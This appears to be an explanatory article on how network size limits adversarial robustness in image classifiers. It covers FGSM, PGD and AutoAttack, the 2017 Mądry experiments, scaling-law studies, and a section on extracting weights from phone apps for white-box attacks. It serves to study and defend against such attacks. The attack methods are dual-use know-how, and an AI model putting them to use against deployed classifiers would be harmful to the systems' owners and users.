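# Model capacity as a limit on adversarial robustness in small neural networks

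## Adversarial training, white-box attacks and what capacity means

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters its input to make it fail. The standard test case is image classification. A classifier takes an image's pixel values, computes a score (a logit) for each of a fixed set of classes, and returns the class with the highest score. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way do well on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can fool them with changes that a person would hardly notice. Adversarial training partly corrects this weakness, but it takes more computation, loses some accuracy on unaltered images, and needs a larger network.

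### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example for an image x with correct label y is an altered image x + δ that the classifier gets wrong, where the perturbation δ stays within a stated limit. A norm measures the size of δ, and the perturbation budget ε caps it. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any single pixel value. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker may change every value at once by up to ε in either direction, so the allowed images fill a box around x. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the summed squares of the changes, and under an ℓ2 budget the allowed images fill a ball around x.

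Most of the experiments on this subject use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which gives 3,072 numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set the budgets that most later work reports, which are 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow different changes. Changing every value by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget, while the ℓ2 budget lets the attacker change one value by 0.5, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. A robustness figure therefore means little without its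 norm and its ε. Researchers choose these budgets so that no allowed change should alter the true label, and Croce and colleagues describe robustness to such changes as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy classifier.

### The min-max objective and one training step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

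$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The trainer then looks for weights that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the data, which is the outer minimization.

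Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size, so in practice an attack stands in for the maximum. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives for each pixel value the direction that raises the loss, and moves every value by the full budget in that direction:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

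One big step works well only if the loss is nearly linear across the whole box. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The projection Π maps any point outside the box to the nearest point inside it, which for ℓ∞ means clipping each pixel value separately.

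Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used settings that are typical of recent practice: a budget of 8/255 and ten PGD steps of 2/255. A training step with these settings runs as follows. The program draws a batch of perhaps 1,024 images and gives each a random starting perturbation inside its box. It then applies ten PGD steps with the weights held still. Suppose one pixel value starts at +5 brightness levels and its gradient stays positive. The first step takes it to +7, the second would take it to +9, and clipping holds it at +8. Ten steps of two levels add up to 20, enough to cross the box from one side to the other, so a bad starting point need not spoil the attack. Only then does the program compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, at the perturbed images, and update the weights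 once. The whole step costs about nine times as much as an ordinary one. (Bartoldson and colleagues use a variant of the loss, TRADES, that also gives weight to the clean images.)

Danskin's theorem guarantees that updating the weights at the attacked images reduces the min-max objective when the functions are smooth and the inner maxima are exact. Real networks meet neither condition, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different perturbations but with very similar losses. The team took this as evidence that an attacker who uses only gradients will seldom do much better than PGD. Later work showed that this was too optimistic as a rule for testing defences, though it has held up fairly well for networks trained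 on the min-max objective.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing that share exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so papers instead report the share that the model still classifies correctly under a particular attack. This is an upper bound, because an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists. The reported figure depends a good deal on the attack. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

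Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced much of PGD's unreliability to its fixed step size, which someone has to tune for each model, and to the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a large constant leaves its decisions unchanged but pushes its probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient rounds to zero in floating-point arithmetic. PGD then has no gradient to follow, so the network looks robust even if it isn't.

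Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. The first is a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls. The second uses the same procedure with a different loss, which divides the gap between the correct logit and a rival's by a difference between high-ranking logits. This keeps rescaling the logits from making the gradient vanish. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. A network by Pang and colleagues shows why it helps to use several attacks. Its accuracy was 93.52% on clean images and 89.48% under the first attack, but 0% under the second.

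AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 deterministic models from published defences, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. Adversarially trained networks lose much less. Robust accuracy for Mądry and colleagues' public CIFAR-10 model fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and Bartoldson and colleagues put the usual gap between their own 40-step PGD test and AutoAttack at about one point. Two networks may therefore be equally robust even if the PGD result for one differs from the AutoAttack result for the other by two or three points.

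RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It accepts only classifiers with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimization loop at prediction time, because defences that break these rules often defeat the standard attacks without being robust. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list at 8/255, with a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. The best model reaches 75.28%, with 93.6% clean accuracy. Bunzel also found that the models' clean accuracy was on average 7.59 points lower than that of ordinarily trained networks with the same or a similar architecture.

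### Why a model on a phone counts as white-box

All the gradient attacks above assume a white-box attacker, one who knows the architecture and the weights. This assumption can be pessimistic for a model on a company's server, but it is the sensible default for a model on a phone, because attackers can take the file from their own phones. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, examined 1,137 model files from Apple's operating systems and found unencrypted learned parameters in 368 of them. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, explain that attackers can copy encrypted models too, because an app must decrypt its model in memory to run it. Phone software usually can't compute gradients, which once looked like a protection. However, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, took 244 models from Android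 apps and converted 92.6% of them back into a form that yields gradients. Attack success rose from 10.23% using look-alike models to 89.03% using the converted ones, with perturbations a hundred times smaller. They advise developers to test on-device models with white-box methods. An attacker who has the weights must still get the altered image to the victim's copy of the model. Huang and colleagues consider this the less practical part of the attack, since users normally control what their own phones take in. It is easier where the model processes messages or pictures that strangers send.

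### What capacity means

A network's capacity is the range of functions it can represent as its weights vary. No single number captures it, and papers on robustness use several measures that may not increase together.

The most common measure of capacity is the parameter count, the number of weights that training adjusts. Width is the number of channels (parallel feature maps) in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. A convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters, w channels in and w channels out has 9w² weights, so doubling the width of a network roughly quadruples its parameters, while doubling the depth roughly doubles them. WideResNet names give the depth and then a multiplier on the width. In Bartoldson and colleagues' list, WideResNet-28-4 has 6 million parameters. Tripling its width (28-12) gives 53 million, and nearly tripling its depth (82-4) gives 20 million.

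Multiply-adds measure the arithmetic needed to classify one image, which matters for a phone's speed and battery. A convolution reuses its weights at every position in the image, so the number of multiply-adds depends on resolution as well as the number of weights. A 3 × 3 layer with 160 channels in and out has 230,400 weights, but it needs about 236 million multiply-adds on a 32 × 32 feature map and about 15 million on an 8 × 8 one.

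Theorists often use the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) instead. It is the size of the largest set of points for which a model can produce every possible assignment of two labels by changing its weights. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3 because they can split three points in a triangle in all eight ways, but cannot split any set of four points in all sixteen. For networks of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, the VC dimension grows as the number of weights times the depth, up to a logarithmic factor. It describes what some setting of the weights could do, not whether training finds that setting.

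Four networks serve as landmarks for size, here in their CIFAR-10 versions:

| Network | Parameters | Multiply-adds per image |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2.30 million | 0.09 billion |
| ResNet-18 | 11.17 million | 0.56 billion |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.48 million | 5.2 billion |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 38.8 billion |

The first three parameter counts come from *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019) and the fourth from Bartoldson and colleagues. The multiply-add counts for the two small networks come from *Discovering Robust Convolutional Architecture at Targeted Capacity* (2020), which counts each multiply-add as two operations, so its figures are twice those in the table. The counts for the two large networks come from *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022). From the top of the table to the bottom, parameters grow by a factor of about 116 and multiply-adds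 by a factor of more than 400.

The parameter count also depends on the dataset. ResNet-18 has 11,173,962 parameters for CIFAR-10 and 11,689,512 in its original form, according to *Improving Machine Learning Robustness via Adversarial Training* (2023). Nearly all of the difference is in the last layer, which scores ten classes for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 in the original. Going from ten to 1,000 classes adds about 1.27 million weights to MobileNetV2, more than half of its CIFAR-10 size.

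### Margins, smoothness and separated balls

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input. A small constant means a smooth function, one that no small step can alter by much. Let m(x) be the classifier's margin at x, the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, so that the answer is right as long as m is positive. If m has Lipschitz constant K in the chosen norm, then

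$$m(x+\delta)\;\ge\;m(x)-K\|\delta\|\;>\;0 \quad\text{whenever}\quad \|\delta\| < \frac{m(x)}{K}$$

No perturbation smaller than m(x)/K can change the answer. With a margin of 2 and K = 50 in the ℓ∞ norm, the safe radius is 0.04, which covers the budget of 8/255 ≈ 0.031. With K = 100, the radius is 0.02 and no longer covers the budget, though an adversarial example need not exist. Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves the radius unchanged, because the margin and K both grow tenfold. This kind of robustness requires a function that separates the classes clearly but changes slowly as the input changes.

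Mądry and colleagues used a drawing of points in a plane to show why robustness can require more capacity, and a version with numbers lets us count the extra units. Suppose points lie in a row at horizontal positions 0, 3, 6, 9 and so on, coloured red and blue in turn, with every red point half a unit above a horizontal line and every blue point half a unit below it. The line separates the colours however many points there are. Now suppose an attacker can move any point by up to one unit in each coordinate. Each point becomes a square two units wide, which is an ℓ∞ ball in the plane, and a robust classifier has to give the whole square one colour. The squares do not overlap, so a robust classifier exists, but its boundary has to weave under each red square and over each blue one because every square straddles the line. With n points, the classifier must change its answer n − 1 times along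 the line. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units can bend its output along a line at most once per unit, so it needs at least n − 2 hidden units, whereas the clean task needs none.

The effect depends on how large the perturbation budget is relative to the points' distance from the line. If the points were two units from the line instead of half a unit, the squares would not cross it and the straight boundary would work for both tasks. Whether photographs are crowded or well spaced in this sense is an empirical question. Mądry and colleagues drew their picture to help explain why the smallest networks they trained against PGD gave every image the same label.

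## The 2017 experiments that tied robustness to network size

The networks that gave every image the same label came from an experiment on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Mądry and colleagues built a small convolutional network at five sizes and trained each size separately on clean images, FGSM images and PGD images. They made the same comparison on CIFAR-10 with two sizes of ResNet. Earlier work on ImageNet had found that capacity matters when training against one-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues extended this finding to PGD, where the effect was much larger.

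### Five sizes of network on MNIST

The smallest network has a convolutional layer with 2 filters, a second with 4 filters, and a hidden layer of 64 units. After each convolutional layer comes a pooling step that keeps the largest value in every 2 × 2 block. The other four networks multiply all three layer sizes by a capacity scale w of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. MNIST tolerates this because most of its pixels are close to pure black or pure white. With a budget above 0.5 the attacker could turn every image uniformly grey. (Mądry and colleagues gave a different set-up in an earlier version of the paper, with 8 hidden units in the smallest network and a budget of 0.1. The numbers here follow the revised version.)

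Two rounds of pooling shrink the image to 7 × 7, so the second convolutional layer passes on 7 × 7 × 4w = 196w values. The hidden layer connects each of these to 64w units, which takes 12,544w² weights. With 5 × 5 filters and the bias terms included, the total is

$$N(w) = 12{,}744\,w^2 + 760\,w + 10$$

The squared term dominates, and more than nine-tenths of the parameters sit in the hidden layer at every scale.

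Mądry and colleagues published the MNIST results as curves without printed values. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, reran the clean and PGD training with the same layer sizes and the same budget, and their accuracies fill the last three columns:

| Scale w | Parameters | Clean accuracy after ordinary training | Clean accuracy after PGD training | Robust accuracy after PGD training |
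|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,514 | 98.25% | 11.35% | 11.35% |
| 2 | 52,506 | 98.72% | 11.35% | 11.35% |
| 4 | 206,954 | 99.07% | 98.15% | 91.38% |
| 8 | 821,706 | 99.20% | 98.85% | 93.51% |
| 16 | 3,274,634 | 99.31% | 99.02% | 94.65% |

With ordinary training, the smallest network already classifies 98.25% of clean images correctly, and 240 times as many parameters add only about one percentage point. PGD reduces the accuracy of all five ordinarily trained networks to 0.00%.

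With PGD training, by contrast, the networks learn nothing at scales 1 and 2 but reach 91% robust accuracy at scale 4. The smaller networks score 11.35%, the share of MNIST test images that show a 1, the most common digit, so they answer "1" to everything. The smallest network on the grid that PGD training works for has about 15 times as many parameters as one that ordinary training handles well. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, also describe a jump in the original curve, from roughly 10% to roughly 90% at about 200,000 parameters. Past the jump, another sixteenfold increase in parameters adds only 3.3 points.

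The exact accuracy depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues tested a network with the layer sizes of scale 16, which scored 93.2% against one run of 40-step PGD and 89.3% against 100-step PGD with 20 random restarts. A correction of this size would not close the gap between scale 2 and scale 4.

According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), the published curves show that networks trained with FGSM become very robust to FGSM, lose some clean accuracy, especially at the smaller sizes, and fail completely against PGD. Mądry and colleagues report that one FGSM-trained network with the layer sizes of scale 16 correctly classified 92.9% of clean images, 99.9% of FGSM images and 0.0% of PGD images.

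### A ResNet and a version ten times wider

On CIFAR-10 the smaller model was a standard ResNet and the larger one had ten times as many filters in each of its three main stages (160, 320 and 640). By a count of the convolutional weights, that takes the network from about 0.46 million parameters to about 46 million. The budget was 8/255. Training used seven PGD steps and the test used twenty. Mądry and colleagues reported these accuracies, along with the final loss on whichever kind of image the network trained on:

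| Training images | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Simple | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.00357 |
| Clean | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.00371 |
| FGSM | Simple | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.00557 |
| PGD | Simple | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

The last row is also the paper's main result for CIFAR-10. It shows how well one large network withstands a range of attacks, including one that maximizes the gap between wrong and right logits, under which the network's accuracy is 46.8%. The result is evidence about capacity only when compared with the row for the simple network.

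The difference between the networks was smaller on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The simple ResNet did not collapse, and a hundredfold increase in parameters raised robust accuracy by only 2.1 points, or by 2.9 points against a seven-step attack. Clean accuracy rose by 7.9 points. The most visible effect of width on CIFAR-10 was therefore that PGD training reduced clean accuracy by less, 7.9 points in the wide network compared with 13.3 in the simple one.

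### The loss on attacked training images

The training losses are better evidence for a capacity limit than the test accuracies. After ordinary training, the two networks have almost the same loss, 0.00357 and 0.00371, so the simple network's 0.46 million parameters are enough to fit the clean training images. They are not enough to fit the same images and labels under PGD attack, where the simple network's loss stops at 1.11 while the wide network's reaches 0.0218. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 33% and 98% for the correct class. On MNIST too, the loss against a fixed attack fell as the networks grew.

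In the 2017 comparison, increasing the network's size improved accuracy greatly on attacked training images but only slightly on attacked test images. The wide network classified every attacked training image correctly but fewer than half of the attacked test images. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* describes this as typical of adversarial training, where after a certain point further training keeps lowering the robust loss on the training set while raising it on the test set.

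A low adversarial loss also doesn't show that a network can resist attacks that weren't used in training. Widening the FGSM-trained network cut its loss from 0.0115 to 0.00557, but its accuracy under PGD stayed at 0.0%.

### Size without adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues observed that capacity alone helps somewhat against one-step attacks, and helps more as the perturbation budget shrinks. Among their ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks, the wide one is 5.2 percentage points more accurate under FGSM. Extra capacity gives almost no protection against PGD, under which the wide network is only 3.5% accurate.

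In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation that assumes the best possible classifier for the clean task never changes its answer within ε of an image that can occur. Such a classifier makes no additional errors under attack, so it is also the best classifier for the combined clean and adversarial objective. A larger network can come closer to it, so ordinary training on a larger network should also bring some robustness. By the same reasoning, adversarial training on a larger network should give better clean accuracy, which fits the rise from 79.4% to 87.3%. Suggala and colleagues reproduced both trends on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with small perturbation budgets.

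Coming close to the ideal on clean images is a weak guarantee, though, as a linear example in the same paper demonstrates. Let the first k of d input values carry the signal and let the other d − k be pure noise. Take the ideal linear classifier w\* and add a weight of size 1/√(d − k) to each noise value. The error on clean inputs rises by at most two percentage points. An attacker who shifts each noise value by 2‖w\*‖²/√(d − k) then changes the score by

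$$(d-k)\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{d-k}}\cdot\frac{2\|w^*\|^2}{\sqrt{d-k}} = 2\|w^*\|^2$$

which is twice the average margin, and the attack succeeds on at least 95% of inputs. The more noise values there are, the smaller the shift the attacker needs. Ordinary training has little reason to remove such weights, which may be why size alone did so little against PGD.

### Why FGSM training fails

The FGSM-trained networks classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, 95.1% against 90.3% for the wide ResNet. This is a symptom of label leaking, in which a network learns to read the label from the perturbation itself. It can do this because FGSM computes its single step from the true label and always produces the same perturbation for a given network and image. Results on transferred images also suggest label leaking. The simple FGSM-trained network correctly classified 90.7% of FGSM images generated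 from an independently trained copy of itself, but only 64.2% of those generated from a network trained on clean images.

In the earlier version of the paper, Mądry and colleagues took label leaking as a hint of insufficient capacity. The CIFAR-10 results don't support that reading, because the gap between FGSM and clean accuracy is larger in the wide network (4.8 points) than in the simple one (3.5 points). In the revised version, they attribute label leaking to the narrow set of examples that FGSM generates. It largely disappears when the perturbation budget is small, because FGSM's single step then finds nearly the same perturbation as PGD.

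### Why a constant answer can win

For a weak enough model, answering "1" to every digit can be the correct solution of the min-max problem, even though it looks like a failure of training. A simpler example uses eleven of the coloured points described earlier, six red and five blue. Each point is half a unit from the line, and an adversary can shift it by one unit. The model is linear, with a logit for red equal to four times the height.

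On the clean points, every logit has size 2 and the right sign, so accuracy is 100% and the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.13. The attacker then moves every point across the line to half a unit beyond it. Every logit changes sign, so accuracy falls to 0% and the loss rises to ln(1 + e²) ≈ 2.13. A model that ignores the input and gives red a probability of 6/11 at every point has a loss of 0.69 and an accuracy of 55%, with or without an attacker.

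No linear model has a lower worst-case loss than this constant one. Height gives each point half a unit of evidence for its colour, but the attacker can take away a whole unit, so putting any weight on height raises the worst-case loss. Horizontal position doesn't help because the red and blue points have the same average horizontal position. Only a model flexible enough to bend its boundary around the eleven squares can do better, and it can bring the loss close to zero.

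With ten equally common classes, a constant answer has a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Suppose a network withstands the attack on 40% of images, where it gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and fails on the other 60%, where the attacker lowers that probability to 0.01. Its average loss is 0.4 × 0.105 + 0.6 × 4.605 ≈ 2.81, which is worse than the constant answer's, even though its robust accuracy is four times as high. The network could reduce its loss by becoming less confident, so the constant answer isn't necessarily its best option. But confident mistakes add heavily to cross-entropy loss, and a weak network makes many of them during PGD training.

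According to Mądry and colleagues, the MNIST collapse occurs because the small network has to sacrifice performance on clean images to gain any robustness.

### Attacks that transfer between networks

Fifth, Mądry and colleagues reported that adversarial examples computed on one network work less well against another as networks grow. For example, on MNIST, when they doubled the number of convolutional filters in a large, ordinarily trained network, its accuracy on PGD images made with an independently trained copy rose from 26.0% to 35.0%.

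The CIFAR-10 evidence is weaker. Among PGD-trained networks, accuracy on adversarial images made against a copy of the network rises from 57.7% in the simple network to 64.2% in the wide one. But the wide network is also more accurate on clean images, and both retain nearly the same share of their clean accuracy, 72.7% for the simple network and 73.5% for the wide one. Among ordinarily trained networks the trend reverses, and accuracy on the transferred images falls from 6.6% in the simple network to 0.0% in the wide one.

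### What the design cannot separate

The experiments varied only the width of the layers, in two families of network. On MNIST, nearly all the added parameters went into the hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, the experiments compared only two sizes, a factor of 100 apart. The results therefore cannot show where a threshold lies for ResNets or how much depth would have helped.

The 2017 experiments also can't establish that the parameter count decides whether a network collapses. Ye and colleagues ran PGD training on two very small CIFAR-10 networks. A plain convolutional network with about 62,000 parameters reached 74.84% clean accuracy with ordinary training but collapsed to 10.00% with PGD training. A ResNet-18 cut to a sixteenth of its width, with about 45,000 parameters, reached 57.16% clean and 34.40% robust accuracy with PGD training. The ResNet learned despite having fewer parameters, but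 it also had shortcut connections and batch normalization, which rescales the activations in each layer during training.

Mądry and colleagues also used a single training recipe for each dataset, and the recipe affects the result. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) describes small CIFAR-10 networks that did not collapse when trained with a modified adversarial objective.

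The most important distinction is between what a network can represent and what training finds. Training could collapse because no robust setting of the weights exists, or because one exists and gradient descent misses it. The robust MNIST networks give some reason to suspect the second. When Mądry and colleagues inspected the first layer of these networks, they found that only 3 of the 32 filters did anything, each through a single non-zero weight. These filters acted as brightness thresholds, which erase any perturbation of a dark pixel that stays below the cut-off. Three such filters would fit into the scale-2 network, which has four in its first layer and still collapsed. However, the later layers may need more capacity, and when the team put these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

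Ye and colleagues tested the smallest MNIST network more directly, with seven ways of setting the initial weights, several optimizers and ten random seeds. Almost every run ended at 11.35% accuracy, with the network giving the same answer for every image. They identified this as a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes although the loss still falls in some directions. Under two of the settings, one run in ten escaped and learned something. So a network with 13,514 parameters has parameter values that give a lower adversarial loss than the constant answer, but training from scratch nearly always fails to find them.

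## How robust accuracy grows with model size, data and compute

Later studies trained hundreds of networks, some about eight times as large as the wide ResNet of 2017, and measured how robust accuracy changes with parameters, training images and compute. Robust accuracy rises slowly with network size, and the amount and quality of training data often matter more.

### Depth on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained ResNets with 152 to 638 layers on ImageNet, using only attacked images. Their budget was 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet. However, their attack pushed each image towards one class picked at random from the 1,000. This is easier to withstand than an attack that can aim for whichever wrong class is nearest, so their figures can't be compared with AutoAttack results. The robust accuracies below are for 2,000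 steps of PGD:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| ResNet-518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

Roughly quadrupling the depth raised robust accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, and robust accuracy was still rising at 638 layers. With ordinary training, clean accuracy improved little beyond 200 layers. Going from 152 to 338 layers added 0.5 points of clean accuracy after ordinary training, compared with 2.4 points of robust accuracy after adversarial training. Xie and Yuille concluded that networks considered deep for ordinary classification still underfit attacked images.

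The differences between neighbouring rows are small enough for training details to matter. Halving the batch size raised ResNet-152's robust accuracy by 1.1 points, about a quarter of the gain from 486 extra layers. Accuracy rose far more, from 20.9% to 39.2%, when Xie and Yuille trained ResNet-152 only on attacked images instead of a mixture of clean and attacked ones. They traced the mixture's lower accuracy to batch normalization, which computed one set of statistics for two very different kinds of image.

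### Size and training recipe on CIFAR-10

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained more than 150 networks to separate the effects of size, data and training recipe. Both width and depth helped, with a small advantage for depth at similar training time. Their best recipe gave these AutoAttack results at 8/255:

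| Network | Parameters | Extra images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-20 | 186 million | None | 56.86% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | None | 57.20% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 500,000 | 62.80% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 500,000 | 65.88% |

With the extra images, a sevenfold increase in parameters added 3.1 points. Changes that add no parameters had effects of similar size. Averaging the weights over recent training steps added 1.4 points to the baseline without extra images, the TRADES loss added 1.1, and replacing ReLU with a smoother activation function added 0.8. Gowal and colleagues beat the previous best result with extra data by 6.35 points, but by only 3.27 when they used a network of the same size. About half of their improvement came from size and half from the other changes. Comparing a small network from one paper with a large one from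 another can easily confuse the effect of size with the effect of such changes.

### Weak returns to compute

Extra training compute can go toward a larger network, more passes over the data, or a stronger attack during training. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) varied all three across 320 CIFAR-10 networks with 36 to 266 million parameters. They divided the range of training compute into 19 bins and fitted a power law to the best AutoAttack accuracy in each. Accuracy grew as compute to the power 0.01. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01 ≈ 1.02, which would take a network from 60% to about 61.4%. The published exponent has only one significant digit, so the gain from 60% could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 points.

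The networks in this study trained on little data for their size. Some used CIFAR-10 alone, and the rest also used one million synthetic images. In the second group, model size made more difference and accuracy rose faster with compute. The low exponent results partly from spending more compute on too few images.

Debenedetti and colleagues also tried to reproduce an earlier recipe with a published accuracy of 63.58%, but got only 59.92% despite checking the code and settings carefully. According to their power law, closing that gap would take more than a hundredfold increase in compute.

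### The scaling-law experiments

Bartoldson and colleagues varied network size and data together, using far more images. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6, 9, 20, 53, 122, 178, 267 and 316 million parameters. The training images came from seven synthetic CIFAR-10 sets of different quality, made with diffusion models and similar image generators. They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. FID ranged from 1.65 for the best set to 35.54 for the worst. Each run used between 5 and 100 million images, almost all of them only once, so longer training meant new data.

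For perfect synthetic images, with an FID of zero, their formula for the loss on attacked test images is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term is the loss due to limited size, the second is the loss due to limited data, and E is what remains when both are unlimited. The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. (L here is the TRADES loss, which combines clean and attacked performance.)

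Two corrections account for imperfect images. E becomes 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16, so worse images raise the loss that no amount of data can remove. B becomes 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28, so adding more of these images helps less.

Because the exponents are small, progress is slow. Doubling the parameters removes about 15% of the size term, and a tenfold increase removes about 42%. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a straight line that converts loss to robust accuracy:

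$$\text{accuracy}\approx 1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

Suppose two networks train on 100 million images with an FID of 1.65. The data term is then 0.109 and the irreducible loss 0.561. For a network with 267 million parameters, the size term is 0.063, which gives a loss of 0.733 and an accuracy of about 71%. For one with 6 million parameters, the size term is 0.158 and the accuracy is about 64%. By this calculation, 44 times as many parameters raise accuracy by about seven points. These accuracies are for 40-step PGD, not AutoAttack.

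### How to spend a training budget

The training compute in these experiments is close to 7,822 × N × D operations. For an ordinary language model, the usual estimate is 6 × N × D. Most of the difference comes from convolutions, which use each weight about 145 times per image in these networks. The rest comes from adversarial training, where each step takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary step.

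The compute-optimal network size and amount of data are those that minimize the loss for a fixed compute budget. With good synthetic images, both should grow roughly as the square root of the budget. In a simpler fit for the worst images, the optimal network size grew faster than the amount of data, with size growing as the budget to the power 0.73 and data as the budget to the power 0.27.

By this standard, the previous best CIFAR-10 network was too large for its training budget. That network, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters, was trained on 50 million synthetic images and scored 70.69% under AutoAttack. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million parameters on a set of 300 million images. It reached 71.59% and needs less than a third as much computation to classify an image.

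The largest run used a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters and 500 million training samples, some of them repeated. It reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 2.1 points higher than that of the 79-million-parameter network, and it used about seven times as much compute, as estimated by the formula for training compute.

### The predicted ceiling near 90%

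With unlimited N and D and perfect images, the loss falls to E = 0.48, which corresponds to 90% accuracy on the straight line. With the best synthetic images in the study, the irreducible loss is 0.56, which limits accuracy to about 84%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take around 10³⁰ operations even with perfect data, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs.

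The study's largest run used a little over 10²¹ operations, so this estimate extrapolates by about nine orders of magnitude. However, a test with people gave a similar ceiling. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled the best network. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some of these clearly showed an object from another class.

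The usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget therefore sometimes changes the true label, although researchers chose it to avoid this. Excluding the invalid images raises the best network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The human figure is only a rough guide because it comes from just three colleagues and the attack targeted the network rather than them.

### Trading size for data

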